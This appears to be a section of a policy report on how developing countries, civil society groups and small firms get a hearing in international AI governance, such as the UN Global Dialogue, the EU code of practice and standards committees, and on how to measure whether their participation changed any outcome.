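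There is no well-documented case of a developing country's government cancelling or changing a purchase because of a language test. Country B's ministry could be the first, since it set its limit in advance and the chatbot exceeded it. It could refuse to renew the contract. If a larger English test puts the rate clearly below 5%, it could instead renew only the English service while the supplier corrects the other.

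## How civil society groups, researchers and small firms get a hearing

A university or a voters' group can run the same language test as Country B's health ministry, but unlike the ministry, it has no contract to cancel, so it has to persuade a government, a UN body or a company to act on the results, usually in a meeting where it has no vote.

### Six ways in

The figures below are rough estimates for a small group in a developing country. They leave out staff pay.

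| Way in | Time | Travel and fees | Usual level of participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accreditation to a UN meeting | A few days for one meeting; a year or more for permanent status | No fee; $3,000–5,000 per person to attend | Attending; being heard with a speaking slot |
| Public consultation | 2–5 days per submission | None | Being heard |
| Expert working group | 2–6 days a month | None if it meets online | Being heard; setting the agenda for those who chair it |
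| Standards committee | 2–4 days a month for two or three years | From nothing to several thousand dollars a year, plus travel | Being heard; a share in the national body's vote |
| Place on a national delegation | 2–4 weeks | $3,000–5,000 unless the government pays | Setting the agenda, if the government adopts the group's wording |
| Joint statement | Half a day to sign; weeks to coordinate | None | Being heard |

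The UN's Economic and Social Council grants permanent accreditation, which gives access to many UN meetings. Applying is free, but a committee of 19 governments can delay a decision for as long as its members keep asking questions. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years before it was accredited in December 2022.

The Global Dialogue in Geneva was much easier to enter. According to the United Nations, organisations had to complete accreditation and register by 25 June 2026, and nobody could attend purely as an individual. CADE reports that more than 1,000 organisations took part. The first day's plenary gave them one hour in total, enough for 30 two-minute speeches. According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, an organisation could also apply to co-lead one of the four thematic sessions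 with a government. Co-leading a session carries far more influence than a two-minute speech, but the United Nations wanted senior representatives for the role, which favours groups with a well-known director.

Standards committees decide much of the technical detail that companies later follow. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that only 9% of the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from civil society. At the international level, national standards bodies cast the votes. A group in Country B can therefore start by asking whether its national body has an AI committee, where one well-prepared member can sometimes decide the country's position.

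A group that joins a national delegation can attend meetings closed to other outsiders, but it has to support the government's position there. In the climate talks of the early 1990s, lawyers from FIELD, a London organisation, advised small island states and sat on some of their delegations. Country B's mission, which has very few staff to follow the 2027 negotiations, could offer a local researcher the same arrangement.

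Researchers can also offer studies to evidence reviews outside the UN panel. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is preparing a report on AI safety in developing countries and wants the first full edition ready for the 2027 Geneva summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). A test of chatbots in Country B's main language would suit the report.

### What civil society asked for in 2026

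In April 2026 a group of organisations wrote to the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue about how to run the meeting. They asked for at least half of the speaking time, a civil society liaison to help the co-chairs, documents seven working days in advance, and reports explaining how the organisers had dealt with each contribution. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue* reports more than 40 signatories, while the version of the letter in Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 32.

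They didn't get most of this. Non-government speakers had a third of the time in the opening plenary. Five civil society coalitions wrote afterwards, in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), that chances to talk directly with governments "remained limited" and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. Their new requests were more modest. For example, they asked the organisers to tell speakers that they were on the list and to stop changing panel formats in the last two weeks before the event. At a separate meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, participants complained that they still couldn't see how their contributions affected the outcome. Civil society had sent more written submissions than any other kind of stakeholder, according to a Digital Futures Lab essay that the Global Network Initiative published in August.

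Two coalitions dealt with substance instead. In the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they asked the Dialogue to:

- end "AI extractivism", by which they meant taking labour, minerals, energy and water from poorer countries without giving them a share of the power
- apply the climate treaties' principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every country has duties but richer ones have more
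- hold companies to account for harm along the whole supply chain
- set fair international rules on data
- invest in public compute for the world

The co-chairs' four points of convergence, which UN ODET reproduces, include a call for investment in computing power, skills and access to technology. This is close to the last demand but leaves out public ownership. The four points also omit differentiated responsibilities and the accountability of companies. A coalition of more than 50 organisations and experts asked for children to be protected from AI, in a statement that Save the Children publicised on the Dialogue's first day. The co-chairs did include child protection, but few governments would object to it, so it might have been included without the statement.

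The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network with 73 member organisations, gave a keynote in the part of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance meant for high-level government speakers. Very few non-government groups had that audience. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Chima (2026) told the ministers that he felt "a bit uneasy" about treating AI as a blank slate, and wanted them to build on existing digital forums such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The co-chairs later called for more coherence among existing initiatives, but many others had asked for this too, so APC can't claim it as its own success.

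Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016, had a stronger position still. She led the session on safe and secure AI with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister. In their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they call for independent testing before release against agreed thresholds, a common baseline for safety, a formal channel between the UN's scientists and its negotiators, and a trust fund to pay for participation. Guterres's November framework includes the testing and the baseline, but he had already called for both in Geneva. There is no sign yet of the trust fund.

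On 29 September, more than 60 organisations and experts called on governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI immediately, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, was among the signatories. Its *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) lists conditions for lifting the halt, including independent certification, disclosure of failed tests and safety spending, criminal liability for executives, and a ban on systems that nobody can reliably control.

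By early December no government had imposed a moratorium, but parts of the statement may still be useful. Country B can't stop frontier development, but its health ministry could include the statement's demand about failed tests in its next contract.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented case of outsiders helping to write rules for frontier developers. The European Commission had leaned towards drafting the code in private but let outsiders take part after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

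Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first online meeting on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 30 September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, while industry made up 21% and the companies that build the models 4%. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups and wrote the drafts. All 13 worked in Europe or North America. Public bodies from other parts of the world could observe, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

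Participants had two weeks to send written comments on each draft, with comments on the first due from 14 to 28 November. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes the meetings held between drafts. Participants submitted questions beforehand through a polling website and voted on one another's, and officials normally considered the top ten. Nobody in the audience could speak or write in a chat. A question about a minority language would have had little chance of reaching the top ten, however serious the problem.

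The model developers had the same meetings plus their own workshops with the experts, the first three weeks before the first draft. The reported list included fifteen American companies. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and a participant from the rights group Article 19 recalls officials saying that only minor changes were still possible. Some of the investigation's sources are anonymous, and Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns on this subject, but the Commission's page confirms the developers' workshops. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that, near the end, the Commission also let a few leading American companies see the latest text when others could not. Nemitz had been a director at the Commission.

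*Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, supports industry's complaint that the developers deserved a larger role because they would have to follow the code and knew the technology. This is a fair reason to ask them whether a test is feasible, but it doesn't explain why, according to the investigation's sources, the other participants never received the promised minutes of those conversations.

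The treatment of discrimination is the clearest sign of how much the access mattered. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it optional. The experts may have had other reasons for the change, and they said that comments from all sides had led to "substantial changes" (Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Under the final code of July 2025, companies with the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to consider fundamental rights only when they look for further risks.

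The developers' main advantage was that they could refuse to sign. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society participant told the investigators. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but the Commission didn't need its signature. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them. They had some reason to stay, since the final code contains protections for independent evaluators.

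Some critics turned to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Campaigners complained that consultants who helped to run the drafting had commercial ties to the developers (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One of the consultants, the think tank CEPS, charged its corporate members €15,000–30,000 a year for benefits that included "input on CEPS research priorities". In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into a different matter, whether the code wrongly excuses companies from some reporting on energy use (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). Complaints are free, but only EU citizens and people or organisations based in the EU can make them, so a group in Country B would need a European partner.

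### What small firms got, and where they disagree with rights groups

Small firms took part in the EU's working groups on the same terms as civil society, without access to the developers' workshops. The outcome was still fairly good for them. The first draft proposed simpler ways for small companies to comply, and under the final code they can ask the EU's AI Office for help with evaluations. Providers of certain open-source models are exempt from some duties, although that exemption was already in the AI Act. The strictest part of the code applies only to the few companies with the most capable models.

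The Commission's separate guidelines of July 2025 probably contain the most valuable concession for small firms. A company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A start-up in Country B that adapts an open-weight model to a local language for the European market would use a tiny fraction of that.

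Rights groups worry that such thresholds leave gaps, because a small firm can do a lot of harm with a badly adapted medical chatbot. Technology companies, start-ups and officials discussed this in a session on Asia at the Geneva meeting after the Dialogue. They agreed that companies of every size have a duty to respect human rights, but that smaller ones are less able to carry out checks. They wanted large companies to share testing tools and expertise, and governments to pay for open-source tools. Only 17 of the day's 180 participants came from industry, so small firms had few people to argue their case.

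The September moratorium would divide the two sides more sharply. It covers the sale and deployment of frontier models, so a firm whose product runs on one would lose its supplier. It also requires "effective containment and shutdown mechanisms" before a model can be certified. The most capable open-weight models would probably fail this condition, since nobody can recall the copies. The coalitions that reported on the Dialogue, by contrast, thought open models could help with innovation, transparency and capacity-building. Civil society groups therefore have to agree on open models among themselves before they can expect small firms to agree.

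Both sides have an interest in what the largest developers disclose. A start-up can't check its medical chatbot properly if the developer of the underlying model won't describe the model's limits, and a rights group needs the same facts to investigate a complaint. The EU code includes a duty to give this information to firms that build on a model. In Country B, the voters' group and local start-ups could send a joint letter that asks for test results in the main language and leaves out open-weight models.

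Groups in rich countries can also end up speaking for people elsewhere. The open letter of 2023 came mainly from British organisations. The April 2026 letter was much better, since more than half of its 32 listed signatories were based in developing countries, four of them in Bangladesh. But many of the groups with permanent staff near the UN's offices are from Europe or North America, and they can attend the informal meetings that shape the wording. The two coalitions focused on the Global South included extraction and public compute in their five demands, whereas the European groups that took part in drafting the code concentrated on fundamental rights and copyright. A northern group that wants to help can offer its meeting pass to a partner in Nairobi or Dhaka and let that partner decide what to say.

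### Which remedies work

| Remedy | Likely cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel grants | About $3,500 per person per trip | Raise attendance; weaker evidence on influence |
| Remote participation | Very little | Large numbers joined the EU process online, but most couldn't speak |
| Translation | About $2,500 per language for 25,000 words | Little evidence either way |
| Pooled secretariat | $60,000 a year, or $3,000 each for 20 groups | Produces joint texts on time; effect on outcomes unproven |
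| Reserved seats | Little money, but governments must change the rules | Strong where the seat has a vote |

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora modelled their trust fund on the one that pays for experts from developing countries to take part in the UN's climate panel. In that panel's latest round of reports, 44% of the authors came from developing countries or former communist economies, up from 37% in the previous round. The money probably helped, though the panel was also trying to choose a wider range of authors. A fund for the UN's food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius, is a more cautionary example. For about a decade it mainly paid for officials from poorer countries to attend meetings. In 2016 its successor switched to strengthening those countries' food standards work at home, because delegates can contribute little when their country has no position on the issues being discussed.

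A grant also doesn't help people attend in person if they can't get a visa. The second Dialogue will take place in New York, and the domestic workers' federation IDWF (2026) warned of visa refusals and invasive screening before a UN migration meeting there. The organisers can supply invitation letters early, but the US government decides who enters. Remote participation therefore matters more, provided that people online can speak. Translation also affects who can take part, and the six official UN languages don't include Swahili, Bengali or Portuguese.

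Coalitions already share some of the work. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members come from rich and developing countries, first formed for a UN review of internet policy and now makes joint submissions on AI. During the EU drafting, the head of the European Writers' Council had no full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. A shared secretariat would have saved her this work. But joint texts, like the G77's positions, may leave out whatever the members disagree on.

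The International Labour Organization (ILO) has the best record with reserved seats. Since 1919, each country has sent four delegates to its yearly conference, two from government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately. In 2026 the ILO adopted protections for platform workers, a group that includes many data labellers. Workers' delegates could vote on that text as well as comment on it. However, established unions usually fill the workers' seat, and a data labeller may not belong to one. The board of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria handles this better because it has separate voting seats for organisations from rich countries, organisations from developing countries, and people affected by the diseases.

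Groups with a seat but no vote have much less influence. The EU pays Small Business Standards to represent small firms in European standards work, and pays similar bodies to represent consumers, workers and the environment. These bodies can comment on drafts, but national standards bodies decide. Similarly, the stakeholder who leads a session at the Global Dialogue has a good deal of influence over the discussion but no influence over what governments later agree.

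Suppose the voters' group in Country B has $10,000 for international work before the second Dialogue in May 2027. It could spend $3,000 on a language test of election answers, $3,000 on its share of a coalition's secretariat, $500 on translating the results and $3,500 on one trip to New York. It should run the test first and send the results to the coalition and Country B's mission by the end of January, while governments are still forming their positions. If the visa doesn't come through, the group can spend the travel money on testing a second language, and Country B's diplomats can still use the results.

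## Judging whether participation changed anything

Country B's diplomats, its voters' group and the donors who pay for their flights will want to know whether the effort was worth it. Counts of meetings, speeches and signatures are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead badly. For example, the British aid programme announced at Bletchley aimed to make at least five African countries "globally influential" on AI. In September 2026, leaders or ministers from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and South Africa spoke about AI at the UN. If speeches were the measure, speeches from two more African countries would meet the goal, even if none of the five had led anyone to change a text.

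### What the existing counts measure

Khalilur Rahman, the president of the UN General Assembly, counted 128 delegations that raised AI in the 2026 General Debate, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders. Four years earlier there had been five. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports 194 speakers in total. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, later said 135 leaders had raised AI.

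Gill was describing the whole high-level week, which also included a Security Council session on frontier AI, covered in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That session may account for the extra seven. But Gill compared his 135 with three in 2017, and PBS's *Artificial intelligence is on the world's mind* gives three for the General Debate alone, so his figure may be a recount of the same speeches. Neither man explained how he counted.

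The gap matters much less than what the speakers wanted. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's promised not to regulate in advance. Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Each of them adds one to the total, so the count shows that governments now think AI is important, but it doesn't show support for any particular measure. The Congolese prime minister's speech is more useful to an evaluator because she backed a specific proposal, the fund for capacity-building.

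Signature counts have similar problems. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cites the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), in which only six of 40 countries had signed all five key declarations and initiatives on AI safety: Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. One of the five items is attendance at the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. The network had nine member countries, eight of them in the sample, so at most eight of the 40 could have met all five. Two other items are statements on military AI. The index's table shows that 20 of the 40 countries signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement.

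The sample also represents developing countries poorly. South Africa is the only African country in it. Kenya was not included but would have scored at least three out of five. That would put it ahead of China and India, which scored two each, even though China builds frontier models and Kenya set none of the agenda at Bletchley. The index gives New Zealand no mark for the Bletchley Declaration, although New Zealand had joined it four months before the index came out.

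*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also cites a 2024 UN count, in which seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all seven of the AI initiatives examined and 118 had taken part in none. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only G7 members could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 is more useful, but the UN left out its own agreements and regional ones. Okolo and Raji survey some of these, reporting that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on AI in 2025 and that UNESCO, which has 194 member states, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

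Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. By July 2025, neither they nor any other Global Majority country had signed it. Measuring participation by signatures would therefore overlook these five countries' work on the text, but count a government that signed without contributing to it.

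A signature may also be missing because a country chose not to sign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China declined to sign at Seoul but signed in Paris. A high participation count can result from how researchers chose their sample. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that 14 of its 20 jurisdictions belong to the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, but the researchers had used participation in international AI governance as one check on their selection.

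Two recent assessments look beyond membership. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) records what governments do as well as what they adopt. It also covers civil society groups' research, lawsuits and monitoring. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, but fewer than 30% had such arrangements for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. This suggests that joining is easier than working together, although only three of the 24 were low- or lower-middle-income countries. Neither assessment can show whether a country changed an international decision.

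### Better measures for each level

| Level | Usual count | Better measure | Where to find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attending | Countries present | Share of the drafting meetings attended by someone who knew the subject | Attendance lists, the mission's diary |
| Being heard | Speeches | Share of written proposals that got an answer with reasons | Organisers' replies and summaries |
| Setting the agenda | Panels or side events hosted | Topics and sentences sent in before the first draft that then appeared in it | Dated submissions, the first draft |
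| Having a say in the decision | Signatures | Changes made, or plans dropped, after the country objected | Successive drafts, voting rules, interviews |

These measures can give very different results for the same country. Suppose Country B's mission attended three of the 12 meetings on the UN's 2025 resolution and proposed four sentences, of which one received a reply and none appeared in a draft. An ordinary count would list Country B as a participant that joined the consensus. The better measures would show 25% attendance, a reply to one proposal in four, no effect on the agenda and no sign that it had a say in the decision.

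A mission can still improve its figures by proposing sentences that nobody would oppose. To prevent this, the foreign ministry should choose two or three demands before the talks begin and give them to someone outside the negotiating team, such as the national auditor. The auditor can keep the list confidential until the talks end so that the other side doesn't learn the country's priorities.

### How to trace a demand

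Influence means that somebody acted differently because of what a participant did. Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell, two political scientists, made this distinction in a 2001 article on campaign groups in environmental talks. They warned against treating access and activity as proof of influence, and recommended following the chain of events and asking what would have happened without the group. The same approach works for a small state:

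1. Find the demand in its exact words, with a date.
2. Find out who proposed it first.
3. Compare it with every draft and with the final text.
4. Look for money, staff or a changed decision.
5. Ask whether this would have happened anyway.

Suppose Country B sends the co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue its sentence on testing AI systems "before and after release, in the main languages of the countries where people use them". In May the governments agree a text that calls for "testing in relevant languages". Frontier developers had already promised more testing across languages at New Delhi in February 2026, and the UN panel recommended it that November. The agreed text leaves out both of Country B's own additions, which were the timing and the link to the countries where people use the system. Its mission perhaps helped to keep the subject under discussion, but it can't claim credit for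 the agreed wording.

If the words "before and after release" had stayed in the text, the case that Country B influenced it would be much stronger, particularly if they first appeared in the draft after Country B's submission and nobody else had used them. An evaluator would then check whether any institute or company started testing before and after release.

The last step is the hardest because nobody can rerun the negotiation. An evaluator can ask the co-chairs why they made the change, check whether a more powerful delegation wanted the same thing, and compare the text with a similar one from talks where nobody asked for the change. The answer will usually be "probably" or "probably not", and a report to a donor should put it that way.

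### Three demands so far

| Demand | Furthest stage reached | Evidence | Would it have happened anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regional representation on the UN Scientific Panel | A changed decision | The resolution requires geographical balance and allows two members per nationality; 17 of the 40 experts come from low- and middle-income countries | Balance, probably; the nationality limit, less clear |
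| Shared compute | Final text | The resolution's clause on capacity-building includes high-performance computing, but there is no budget, no Bridgetown chip pool and no sign of a payment from the proposed global fund | Too early to say, since nobody has received anything |
| Safety testing in local languages | Staff time | Institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili; no government is known to have changed a purchase because of such a test | Much of it, probably; the Swahili part, probably not |

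The panel has gone furthest, but developing countries can claim only part of the credit. World leaders had already used the Global Digital Compact to ask for "balanced geographic representation" six months before the G77 listed its demands in March 2025. Guterres had also chosen a regionally mixed AI advisory body in 2023. The G77 probably helped make the wording firmer. The limit of two experts per nationality may have changed who was appointed, since China has reached it.

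The demand for shared compute looks more successful than it is because many groups have made it and it appears in many texts. A second declaration in favour of shared chips would leave the demand at the same stage, while a single machine with hours reserved for safety tests would advance it two stages.

The language tests are harder to attribute to developing countries' participation because richer countries led the joint exercise and had their own reasons to run it. But the other institutes would have had little reason to test Swahili without Kenya, so its inclusion is plausibly a small effect of Kenya's participation.

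### Where the method fails

Much of the bargaining takes place in private. According to RUSI, The Times reported during the 2025 Paris summit that the United States had insisted the statement leave out existential risk, AI's environmental effects and the United Nations. The final statement had "sustainable" and "planet" in its title, and the United States refused to sign. The statement did leave out existential risk, but the French hosts may have wanted that themselves. Without the press report, people comparing the texts would not have known about the US demand.

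Country B's diplomats can reduce this problem by writing a dated note after each private conversation of what they asked for and what the other side replied. An evaluator should then interview both sides separately. People tend to exaggerate their own part, as the Carnegie Endowment may have done over Bletchley. Confirmation from the official who agreed to a request is therefore stronger evidence than a claim by the person who made it.

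Blocking a proposal can also be a success, even if the final text doesn't show it. The UN resolution's clauses on states' nominations and on the nationality limit were in the third revision, missing from the fourth and back in the final version. Someone who compared only the third revision with the final text would miss this, though some delegation probably fought hard to restore the clauses. The opponents of a plenary of governments also succeeded by keeping it out. A government should write down what it wants to prevent as well as what it wants to add.

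Tracing also works badly for one member of a large group. When the G77 wins a clause, any of its 134 members can claim credit. Country B would need the group's internal drafts to show that it had supplied the wording, and the group may not let it publish them. In that case, it's more honest to judge the group's influence and report separately what Country B did inside the group.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes continuously evaluating countries' participation and linking the results to their international reputation, to discourage governments from withdrawing. If the evaluators counted signatures, a government could protect its reputation by signing everything. It would also lose standing if it refused to sign a bad text, even though refusing may be the most useful thing it can do.

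### Small delegations in climate and health talks

Researchers have studied small delegations in climate and health negotiations for much longer than in AI. Evgeniya Plotnikova, Sarah Hill and Jeff Collin (2014) examined attendance at the first four conferences on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. Most countries attended, but poorer countries sent smaller delegations than rich ones, a difference that a simple count of countries would miss. Representation from other regions improved when the conference took place outside Europe. The Global Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, so it won't get this benefit.

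Heike Schroeder and colleagues (2012) found similar inequalities in the climate talks and concluded that differences in the size and make-up of delegations hindered fair negotiation. A lone delegate can't attend two drafting groups at once.

Small delegations have had some influence when they worked together. In 1994 the Alliance of Small Island States proposed the first draft of a climate protocol, under which rich countries would cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but the overall cut was only about 5%, with a later deadline. The islands had helped to set the agenda, although the 20% figure resembled one from a 1988 conference in Toronto. Carola Betzold (2010) describes their strategy as "borrowing" power. Having very little of their own, they relied on moral arguments about their survival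 and on help from outsiders, such as the London lawyers who advised them.

Indonesia got a larger change by withholding something that others needed. In early 2007 it stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization, after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, member states adopted a framework under which manufacturers that receive such samples promise vaccines, medicines or other benefits in return. Companies also pay about $28 million a year towards preparing for pandemics. This case passes nearly every step of the test, with a dated demand, a new text and money. The framework probably would not have been adopted without Indonesia's refusal, because countries had shared flu samples for decades without such a deal. But the refusal was risky, since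 a delay in studying the virus could have led to deaths in Indonesia and elsewhere. A country that holds recordings in a rarely written language could bargain in a similar way with much less danger.

Some demands take far longer to meet than a donor's funding cycle. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of small island states, an international insurance pool to compensate countries for damage from rising seas, with compulsory payments from rich countries. Governments did not agree to create a fund for climate loss and damage until 2022, and contributions to it are voluntary, so after 31 years the islands had won only part of what they asked for. Anyone judging the proposal after five years would have called it a failure. Country B should keep its dated submissions where the next official can find them, and review the results in the year after the talks and again perhaps five years later.
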